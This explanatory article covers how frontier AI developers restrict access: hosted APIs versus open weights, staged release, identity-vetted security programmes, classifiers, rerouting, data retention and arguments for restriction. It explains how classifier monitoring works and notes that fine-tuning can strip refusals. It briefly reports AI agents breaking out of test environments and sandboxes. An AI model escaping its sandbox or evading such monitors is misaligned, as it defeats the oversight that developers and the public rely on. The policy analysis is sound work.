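# Restricting access to frontier AI models, and whether voluntary restraint can replace legal limits

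## What it means to restrict access to an AI model

Restricting access to an AI model means that its developer offers the model, or some of its abilities, only to approved users or under conditions the developer can change later. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the skills that make them useful to a programmer or a biologist overlap with those an attacker would want. Developers restrict access by checking who their customers are, blocking certain kinds of answer, and sometimes keeping a model in-house. Public debate often fails to distinguish these restrictions from limits on training, which apply earlier.

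### Weights and hosted models

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training. Anyone who has the file and computers powerful enough to run it can use the model without its developer knowing. They can also train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta later published, has 405 billion.

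A developer can hand over the file containing a model's weights, or keep it and let customers send requests to the model. In a hosted arrangement, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. The customer's software sends text to it through an application programming interface, or API, and gets text back without receiving the weights.

Nearly all restrictions on a model depend on requests passing through machines that the developer controls. The developer can log a request, refuse it, or run it past a classifier, a separate automated system that flags or blocks requests and answers in a forbidden category. It can also close an account after the fact. OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using two of its models, and pointed out that this would have been impossible had the weights been public, since the hackers could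 have run the models on their own hardware. Access to a whole model can also be withdrawn. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a restricted model, records that an earlier version, Mythos 5, became unavailable to customers and came back for a set of US organisations only after the US government approved it.

Developers have none of these controls over downloaded weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, come with "no undo button". Nobody has a list of the machines that hold copies. Anyone who downloads the model can switch off the filters that ran alongside it, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can erode the refusals the developer trained in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after such a release as international and irreversible. Researchers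 are trying to build safeguards that still work after the model is downloaded, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that approach shows promise for broad areas of knowledge, but making a finished model "unlearn" something robustly has proved hard.

Developers have more control over a model they host than over one whose weights they publish, but that control is incomplete, because users find ways round the safeguards and a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers. Publishing the weights, in turn, doesn't make a model usable by everyone. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, whether something is available, from access, whether a given person can actually use it. By its early-2025 figures, running Llama 3.1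 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total, before servers. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about $256,000 worth of processors. A government could easily afford this, but a hobbyist could not. Renting the processors lowers the barrier, and small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's larger reasoning model could already run on a personal computer.

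### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the standard description of the range from closed to open. It lists six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, API access, downloadable weights, and fully open, where the training data and code are released with the weights. Solaiman treats whether access is gated or public as a separate choice that a developer can make at the middle levels. The table below regroups her levels by what each party can do.

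| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully internal | Read whatever the developer publishes about the model | Use the model itself, change it, release it later | DeepMind's Gopher, when announced |
| Approved partners | Send requests, after vetting | Log, filter, suspend, add or drop partners | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
| Filtered public API | Send requests, within filters and usage limits | Log, filter, close accounts, withdraw the model | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
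| Fine-tuning through an API | Also train a version on their own examples, on the host's machines | All of the above, and refuse a proposed modification | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Open weights | Run, alter and pass on the model | Pursue breaches of a licence, if it can find them | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |

The order is approximate. A developer might let a vetted partner fine-tune a model that the public can only query, and the public may get more from a lightly filtered API than a partner gets under a narrow contract. The largest difference is between the last row and the rows above it.

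Solaiman noted that restricting who can download a model works poorly, because researchers pass the files to colleagues and the developer cannot see them do it. When Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, someone leaked the weights 12 days after the first hosted release. She also argued that every level of access has drawbacks. Open release lets outsiders audit and study a model but makes misuse harder to control, while closed release leaves the decisions to a few rich companies. In the releases she tracked from 2018 to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be more open, and more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be more closed.

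### From GPT-2 to structured access

This argument became public with GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented a model that could write coherent paragraphs and announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write fake news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

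OpenAI then carried out a staged release, publishing a family of models one at a time and pausing after each to look for harm. It released the version with 124 million weights in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Outside partners got the larger versions early for research. A group at Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists. In August OpenAI still treated the final release as conditional, since a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version could change the plan. Such evidence could stop the next release, but OpenAI could not recall a version it had already published.

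At the end of the nine months, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they had monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but no direct misuse. They added that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. By then, a group at Brown University had already published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. The low misuse is weak evidence of whether restriction works, because one would expect it either if the delay helped or if GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

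OpenAI released GPT-3 differently. It put the model behind an API, open at first only to approved customers, and gave three reasons for not publishing the weights (OpenAI, 2020). Selling access would pay for research, few others could run such large models anyway, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which it could not do once the weights were published. Before a customer's application could go live, it had to pass a review that considered how open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI also said it would cut off uses such as harassment and spam. Restricting access served both the company's commercial interests and safety, so the episode provides little evidence of what a company does when the two conflict.

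Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, turned this practice into a general argument. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a model and its user that prevents harmful use and also prevents the user from altering or copying the model to escape the controls. Shevlane started from the idea that a model is both information and a tool. He argued that a developer that can only share or withhold information has no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. He cited DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because the text was often offensive. Users could not produce text with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code, which gave them full use of the model.

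He had two further reasons. First, nobody can take information back once they have shared it, which is a serious defect when a technology's effects are hard to forecast. Second, a developer that shares information has to trust both the first recipient and everyone that recipient might pass it to. Giving people limited use of a tool without handing it over avoids these problems. GPT-2's release did not meet this standard, because OpenAI had selectively disclosed smaller models, which were worse at everything, including good uses.

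Shevlane addressed the objection that structured access gives power to developers. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to minors. His argument for structured access is therefore partly an argument for institutions to govern it, which mostly did not exist in 2022.

### Four limits that people run together

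A good deal of confusion comes from using "restriction" for four different things.

A developer can limit who may use a model by vetting customers, and can limit what the model will do by training it to refuse and putting filters around it. These two kinds of limits are independent enough to work on a single set of weights. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is for wider use and has safeguards that block or weaken it in risky areas, while Mythos goes to vetted security teams and life scientists.

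A developer can also practice deployment restraint by not releasing a model, or by delaying or narrowing its release. The model's weights can still be stolen, and the company may go on using the model internally. This internal use is no longer marginal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes developers using AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. Its research priorities include ways for outside authorities to learn of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds.

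A development limit is something else again: a rule on whether, how fast or under what conditions anyone may train a model at all.

Anthropic's actions in April 2026 show the difference between restricting access to a model and restricting its development. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, admitted only selected partners, and said it would develop safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs before offering models of that class widely. These measures cover who can use a model, what it can output and whether it is released. In the same statement, Anthropic said the new safeguards would arrive with an upcoming Claude Opus model. Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 have followed, each open only to vetted organisations. The restrictions did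 not require Anthropic to delay training any of these models or to train them on a smaller scale.

Companies make this distinction in their safety frameworks, the published policies that link a model's measured abilities to the safeguards the developer says it will apply. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes it, Meta's framework calls for not releasing a model if the risk is "high" and stopping development if it is "critical". OpenAI's requires safeguards at its "high" level and a halt to further development at "critical" until those safeguards meet a stricter standard. Both frameworks therefore include a voluntary limit on development, at least on paper, but it applies only at the top of the scale.

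### Voluntary restraint, binding law and the cases between

Restraint is voluntary when a developer chooses it and can drop it without legal penalty. A binding law is one that a public authority can enforce even against a developer that never agreed to it. Either kind of limit can apply to developing a model or to deploying it. For example, a company may promise to stop training, while a legislature may regulate releases, or only disclosure, without restricting training.

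Several arrangements fall in between. The weakest is a published promise, such as the commitment that 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write and publish safety frameworks. A company that breaks its promise damages its reputation, but it can usually rewrite its own framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stronger. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it is meant to help them comply with the EU AI Act, which is mandatory.

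Some developers use contracts to restrict how people use their models. OpenAI's GPT-2 agreement with its research partners put duties on the partners, and the licences attached to some downloadable models forbid certain uses. These contracts let a developer hold users to the terms, but they do not oblige the developer to keep restricting anything. Solaiman observed that licences on downloadable models are hard to enforce because nobody can watch how people use them.

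A promise can also become legally enforceable through consumer protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that falsely tells customers it applies a certain safeguard may face legal action. The case would concern whether the statement was true, not whether the safeguard was good enough. A company that made no promises about safeguards would not face a case on this ground.

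People who agree on these definitions still disagree about whether restricted release prevents or delays enough harm to justify what it withholds from legitimate users. They also disagree about whether voluntary restraint by companies can replace binding limits on development.

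## How developers decide who may use what

Developers of hosted frontier models check customers before giving them access, then check the requests they send. The developer looks at which country a customer is in and who owns it, then at who the applicant is and what they have agreed to. These checks determine which version of a model the customer can use. Classifiers then examine the text of each request, and the developer may keep the exchange for a month in case it turns out to be part of a larger pattern of activity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as converging on "selective access", which lets them control the models with the strongest hacking skills while still selling them.

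### Country, identity and contract

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China. Companies in excluded countries could get round such a list by opening subsidiaries abroad, so in September 2025 Anthropic also barred organisations anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or through intermediaries, by companies from those countries.

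Restricted models are available in even fewer places. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it offered the model only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to add others in the US and abroad, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company had made its first restricted model, Mythos Preview, more widely available, extending it to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. OpenAI offers its trusted access programme, Daybreak, only in some regions. The programme loosens a model's safeguards for security workers whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

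An ordinary account usually requires only an email address and a payment card. Daybreak requires individuals to have a paid plan, prove they are at least 18, pass an identity check and use a hardware security key, which is a small physical device holding a login secret that nobody can copy off it. A login secret stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Anthropic has its own scheme for security workers, the Cyber Verification Program, and tells individual applicants to have a physical passport, driving licence or identity card ready, along with a phone for a live selfie. The identity check establishes who opened the account, while the hardware key makes it harder for somebody else to take the account over, as a criminal with no hope of approval would try to do.

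Approved customers must also accept terms of use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for that scheme, bars every member, however well vetted, from mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), extortion, physical damage and election interference. OpenAI confines Daybreak to systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test, and bars customers from reselling the access or building it into a product. Such terms give the developer grounds to cut a customer off and give an honest firm a reason to police its own staff. They can't stop a determined attacker, though, and the developer usually can't see whether a target's owner gave permission.

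### One model under two names

Anthropic separates customers mainly by offering one set of weights under two names, Fable and Mythos. It began doing this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to everybody and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Classifiers screen requests to Fable for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When one flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the first Mythos users.

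At launch Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. In the other 95% or more, Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. The rate varies between users, however. Someone who analyses malicious software for a living might be interrupted several times in a morning, while a novelist might never be. Anthropic admitted that it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner.

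Anthropic has since loosened its restrictions twice. With Fable 5.1 in September, it told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. This was partly because Fable 5.1, unlike Fable 5, was allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still could not write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). In early testing across three products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* gives the reductions as about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology.

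If the two reductions in cybersecurity blocks compound, these blocks are about 16% as frequent in Fable 5.2 as in the June model. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic measured the two reductions on different sets of products. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since blocks fall both when a classifier makes fewer mistakes and when the developer lets more through. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1, but how far outsiders have tested such claims is a separate question.

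The filters also appear to lower benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models have identical weights, so the gap probably arose because the safeguards handed some tasks to a weaker model, even though nobody had set the problems with bad intent. The gap was smaller for the later pair on a set of scientific research tasks, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%.

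Mythos 5.2 is in practice one model with several sets of permissions. For security customers, Anthropic adjusts the cybersecurity safeguards according to the customer's tier and always leaves the biology safeguards in place. For biologists, it adjusts the biology safeguards and leaves the cybersecurity safeguards in place. Mediasat's claim that Mythos 5.2 has none of Fable's restrictions is therefore too strong.

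OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks on systems under test. Blue makes two general models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, less likely to refuse security requests. The flagship, GPT-6 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue customers unless their organisation also has Red approval. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a customer needs Red itself.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained specifically for authorised vulnerability research, sits above both tiers. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI rated it "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework, up from "High" for its predecessor. The company released it first to selected Red customers, including the security teams of Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and said the other approved Red customers would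 get it within weeks. OpenAI still checks whether the model's behaviour matches what these users are authorised to do, and restricts requests that could severely harm essential services. Unlike Anthropic's pairing, training a separate model keeps the extra skill out of the weights that serve the public. But Astra still needs its own filters, because GPT-6 Cyber was built from it.

Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

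A customer can also benefit from a restricted model without prompting it directly. In August 2026 Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that partners' security tools would get the model too. Business customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can use Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2. The developer needs to know less about these users because the developer decides what the model does inside the product.

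### The verification programmes compared

The table sets out Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers for security work, as their help pages describe them. An API key is the password a program uses to send requests. "Not stated" means the company's description of the tier gives no such rule.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main evidence | Approved users | Sign-in and key rules | US government part in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
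| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check; description of the security work | No default limit | Multi-factor sign-in; new API keys at least every seven days, and no long-lived keys from 15 December 2026 | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | The same, plus proof of professional testing work | Up to 75 | Phishing-resistant sign-in; API keys switched off in Anthropic's developer console; company-controlled devices | Not stated |
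| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authority to test critical systems; a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow | Up to 25 | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection | Joint review of every application |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Identity or business check; intended use | Not stated | Hardware key for individuals; an administrator switches access on for organisations | Not stated |
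| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only, with a few exceptions | Separate eligibility decision | Not stated | Enforced single sign-on | Not stated |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | Separate approval for this model | Not stated | By default, API requests only from approved network addresses | Not stated |

Anthropic publishes a checklist, so applicants can roughly judge whether they qualify before applying. OpenAI says it weighs factors including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". For the last factor, OpenAI must judge how useful a customer would be, and a harmless applicant could fail that test. OpenAI also warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access.

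Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier, is for teams that test critical infrastructure, such as power grids, flight systems and the networks banks use to pay each other, by attacking it with permission. Running such a system isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic steers most operators towards Defense Access because it considers their work defensive.

Biology has its own programme. In June Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests on Fable to the weaker model, which it conceded was overly broad. It did this because Mythos 5, without any training for the task, had beaten specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy. The same skill might help somebody design a dangerous virus. By September Anthropic's biology safeguards were firing 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary questions,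 but it still sent research questions to an Opus model.

Professional researchers can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Members get Mythos with safeguards that allow professional research and development, but the cybersecurity safeguards stay on. The first members enrolled in September, and by November Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply.

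### One firm's application

Suppose a firm in Ohio employs 14 penetration testers, whom other companies hire to break into their networks and report the security holes. Fable routes requests for this work to a weaker model, so the firm wants Red Team Access.

The firm uses Claude on a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, so it moves to an Enterprise account. One of the account's owners submits a single application for the whole firm, with its legal name, address and business registration number, and has photo identification ready. The firm attests that it has phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks on staff.

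Next the firm has to show that it tests systems for a living. Any one of several credentials in its own name would be enough, such as an accreditation from a recognised testing body or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The Ohio firm has none, so it takes the route for smaller firms, which requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two or more testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A new company set up as a front would struggle to produce all four quickly, but an honest firm less than a year old would also have to wait.

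Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but warns that heavy demand is slowing reviews. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits.

This approval covers only the firm's own systems, but all of the firm's work is on other people's systems. To use Claude for clients, it must file a second application to register a "managed service", which it cannot do until the first is approved. The firm's testers may operate the model, but clients may see only finished work that staff have reviewed, never the raw output. A company officer must sign off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week, so the full process takes at least three weeks. A firm that starts client work before this second approval breaks the terms and can lose its place. The firm cannot sell a tool that lets clients prompt the model themselves, because Anthropic does not yet accept applications for that.

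Finally, an administrator assigns the testers to a role that has access. The firm's 14 people are within the limit of 75. A larger firm using Anthropic's developer console would need to keep count, because every administrator takes up a seat and exceeding the limit cuts off everyone until the number is back within it. If a power company hired the Ohio firm to attack its grid controls, the firm would have to apply again for Specialized Access, which involves the US government and has no target date for an answer.

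At OpenAI, the same Ohio firm would fill in an intake form, and Persona, an identity-checking company, would then contact it to verify the business. OpenAI would then run its own checks and decide whether the firm may have Blue, Red or both. Even if the firm got Red, it might not be allowed to use it for clients. OpenAI lets customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. Yet OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits Daybreak to internal security work and rules out "externally offered security services", which are what the firm sells. OpenAI points customers with outside-facing work to a separate partner programme. The firm would be wise to settle which programme covers its work before counting on Daybreak for a paying job.

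### Classifiers and rerouting

Classifiers apply to all customers, including those who have been through these steps. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage system for Claude Opus 5. First, a small detector called a probe examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe takes so little computation that it can run on every request. When it flags something, a second model trained for the purpose judges the input and the output. The system checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connected tools, so a suspicious document can trigger it even when the user's question is harmless.

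The developer then has to choose what to do about a flagged request. The older approach is to refuse it. Anthropic now usually reroutes it to another model, and the user is told. On Fable 5.2, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. OpenAI's system can also block a request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model. The model may separately decline to help, so a Daybreak customer whose request gets through the system may still be refused.

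Telling users that a request tripped the classifier lets attackers adjust their requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to make the model less useful for building frontier language models by altering prompts or adjusting the model's internal workings, without notifying users or switching them to another model. Its announcement, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the share of traffic affected at about 0.03%. Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours. The changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, dated two days after the launch, calls the original scheme an initial version. Covert weakening would be harder for attackers to probe, but honest customers would be unable to tell a restriction from a bad answer.

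### Why most alarms are false

The case for rerouting is mostly arithmetic. In an example with invented numbers, people hold 1,000,000 sessions with a model, and in 20 of them someone is trying to do serious harm. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones would flag 19 malicious sessions and about 30,000 harmless ones.

It catches 19 of the 20. It also flags 3% of the other 999,980 sessions, which is about 30,000. The chance that a flagged session is really malicious is therefore

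19 / (19 + 30,000) ≈ 0.06%,

or about one in 1,580. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem: when the thing one is looking for is very rare, even a small error rate on everything else swamps the true finds.

Catching more attackers barely helps, since a perfect catch rate would add only one true alarm. Reducing false flags helps more, but even cutting their rate tenfold, to 0.3%, would leave about 3,000 false alarms for the same 19 real ones. For half of all alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 53,000 harmless sessions.

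A second check of the kind Opus 5 has does much better. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones, 18 attackers and 300 innocent users remain flagged, so about 6% of the remaining alarms are correct. But if both models wrongly flag the same kinds of harmless request, the second check will clear far fewer than 99% of the false alarms.

If the developer bans every account flagged in its original 30,000 alarms, and each session belongs to a different person, it bans 30,000 innocent customers to stop 19 attackers. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the good done by hindering one attacker is more than about 1,580 times the harm done to one innocent user. Banning someone from a tool they work with every day harms them substantially, while giving them one answer from an older model harms them only slightly, so rerouting can be worthwhile even when banning is not.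 The same calculation suggests why a developer might accept very broad filters in biology, where a single successful attack could do enormous harm.

Rerouting also hinders the attacker less, because he keeps his account, can try again, and may still get some use from the weaker model. This is less of a problem if the developer can combine the evidence from repeated attempts.

Verifying users can reduce false alarms without improving the classifier. Many false alarms come from people whose honest work looks like an attack. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker can send exactly the same words, so no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, but a business registration and a client reference can. Suppose 20,000 of the 30,000 false alarms come from security professionals, who all go through vetting and move to a version with looser filters. About 10,000 false alarms remain among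 the public, and the odds that an alarm is real improve from one in 1,580 to about one in 530. The strict filter on the public version now interferes with less legitimate work, so the developer has less reason to loosen it.

Vetting applicants shifts some mistakes to the application stage, where a reviewer can reject an honest tester or admit a dishonest one. Admitting an attacker is worse than missing one harmful session, because the attacker can use a model with fewer filters until someone notices. Rejected applicants' complaints are central to the dispute over whether the benefits of restricted release outweigh its drawbacks.

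### Monitoring and zero data retention

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time will miss an attacker who splits a task into many requests that are each harmless on their own. To detect the attack, the developer has to examine the requests together, which requires storing them.

Many large businesses have arranged for the opposite, called zero data retention, in which the developer processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. Anthropic's version allows some exceptions, such as limited technical data that speeds up repeated requests, but Anthropic does not store the content. Banks, hospitals and law firms like the arrangement because a developer can't leak or hand over data it hasn't stored.

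In June 2026 Anthropic ended zero retention for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required every customer to let it hold their traffic for 30 days, including those who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch new kinds of attack, particularly those that run across many requests, and to find and correct false alarms. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a staff member looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero retention, but not ordinary subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic said it already kept.

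CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the requirement had kept financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms from adopting the models, because storing their data would violate privacy rules, including the European Union's data protection law. The requirement was meant to prevent misuse, but it shut out some of Anthropic's most closely regulated customers, who were not the most likely attackers.

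Anthropic's proposed remedy is to keep the records but leave them with the customer. The company designed the system with more than 100 customers and announced it in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated software searches them for signs of misuse. When it finds any, it alerts the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads the alert.

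This should work well for a bank worried about a stolen password or a rogue employee, since the bank wants to know and has staff to investigate. It looks weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, because a front company alerted to its own behaviour would have no reason to act. Customer-side monitoring therefore makes it more important to vet customers beforehand. It also gives customers more alerts to handle, most of them presumably false for the reasons above.

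In November the system was still in private beta, with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. Until it is ready, eligible organisations may use Fable with zero retention, and eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero retention may keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore cannot review past requests from some of the customers with the loosest filters. For them it has to rely on its vetting and on classifiers that run when a request is made.

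OpenAI pursues the same goal differently. It offers approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models and has built a system called Private Safety Processing, which is supposed to detect misuse spread across many requests without OpenAI reading the prompts. Neither is included with Daybreak. Customers must request zero retention separately, and a project that has it will generally also need Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

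### Losing access

A developer can suspend a customer if the evidence against them is strong enough. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a member's access to the Cyber Verification Program at its "sole discretion" when it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can limit an account temporarily while leaving the rest of the service running.

People also lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse. An individual Daybreak user who switches off the required account security, or no longer has a qualifying hardware key registered, can lose approval and must then repeat the identity check. OpenAI once found a fault in its own verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and asked those users to reapply under the current requirements, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed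 verification or explain which check the applicant failed. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects may reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

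## The arguments for and against restricted release

Vetting and filtering take up honest customers' time, reduce their privacy, and leave some customers without access to the model. Developers justify these restrictions mainly by saying they give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have equally good tools. Advocates of open models doubt that restriction prevents much harm, and they object to a few companies deciding who gets access. Security workers complain that the restrictions hold them back while criminals use whatever tools they like.

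### A head start for defenders

Anthropic set out the argument for restricted release in April 2026, when it first gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Many software flaws go unnoticed for years because few people have the skill to find and exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), frontier models have sharply reduced the skill, cost and effort required. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It matters a great deal whether maintainers or criminals get the model first, because the same discovery can be used to repair software or to attack it. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

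OpenAI makes the same case. In August, its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) proposed giving trusted users the best models before attackers use AI at scale. A month later, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months, and called the time remaining a "defender's window".

The head start helps defenders only if they find the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and the repairs reach the machines that need them. If a maintainer publishes a repair and a hospital doesn't install it, the hospital may be worse off than before, because attackers can study the repair to learn where the flaw is.

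Developers also argue that they can widen access later but can't recall published weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) accepts this point, though it is broadly sympathetic to open models. This is a strong reason to host a new model before publishing its weights, but a weaker reason to limit a hosted model to vetted customers, since the developer can also withdraw access from the general public. Withdrawing access doesn't undo the harm attackers have already done, however, and they will still know about any flaws they have found.

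The third argument is that identified users can be held to account. An approved customer who misuses a model can be traced, is bound by a contract, and risks losing business. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) compares the system to the rules for American banks, which must verify who is behind each account, learn the customer's normal activity, and look harder at risky customers. The comparison is good, but a bank can usually see where the money went, while an AI developer often can't see what happened to the code its model wrote.

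Vetted organisations can also be targets. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) quotes Justin Beals, who runs the security company Strike Graph, as saying that "opacity is not a security strategy". He supported a controlled rollout but argued that attackers would go after the organisations with access, and he wanted continuous checks on them. The rules on hardware keys and short-lived API keys partly address this objection.

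OpenAI has another reason to be careful: a model with reduced safeguards might misbehave without anyone asking it to. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run such models in isolated environments and monitor them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, reports that OpenAI trained its newest security model to be more cautious about what the user intends, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. A large security team can probably follow OpenAI's advice more easily than a member of the public.

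### Restriction as a way to buy time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, supports some restriction but thinks it can't last. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) replies to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she doesn't think the answer is to indefinitely prevent the technology from spreading.

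Her argument depends on the difference between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed ability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so governments can keep track of the few organisations able to do it. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it falls tenfold each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in three years, and governments would have to watch thousands of possible developers instead of a handful. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is fixed in this sense, because it is just as dangerous on a cheap computer as on an expensive one.

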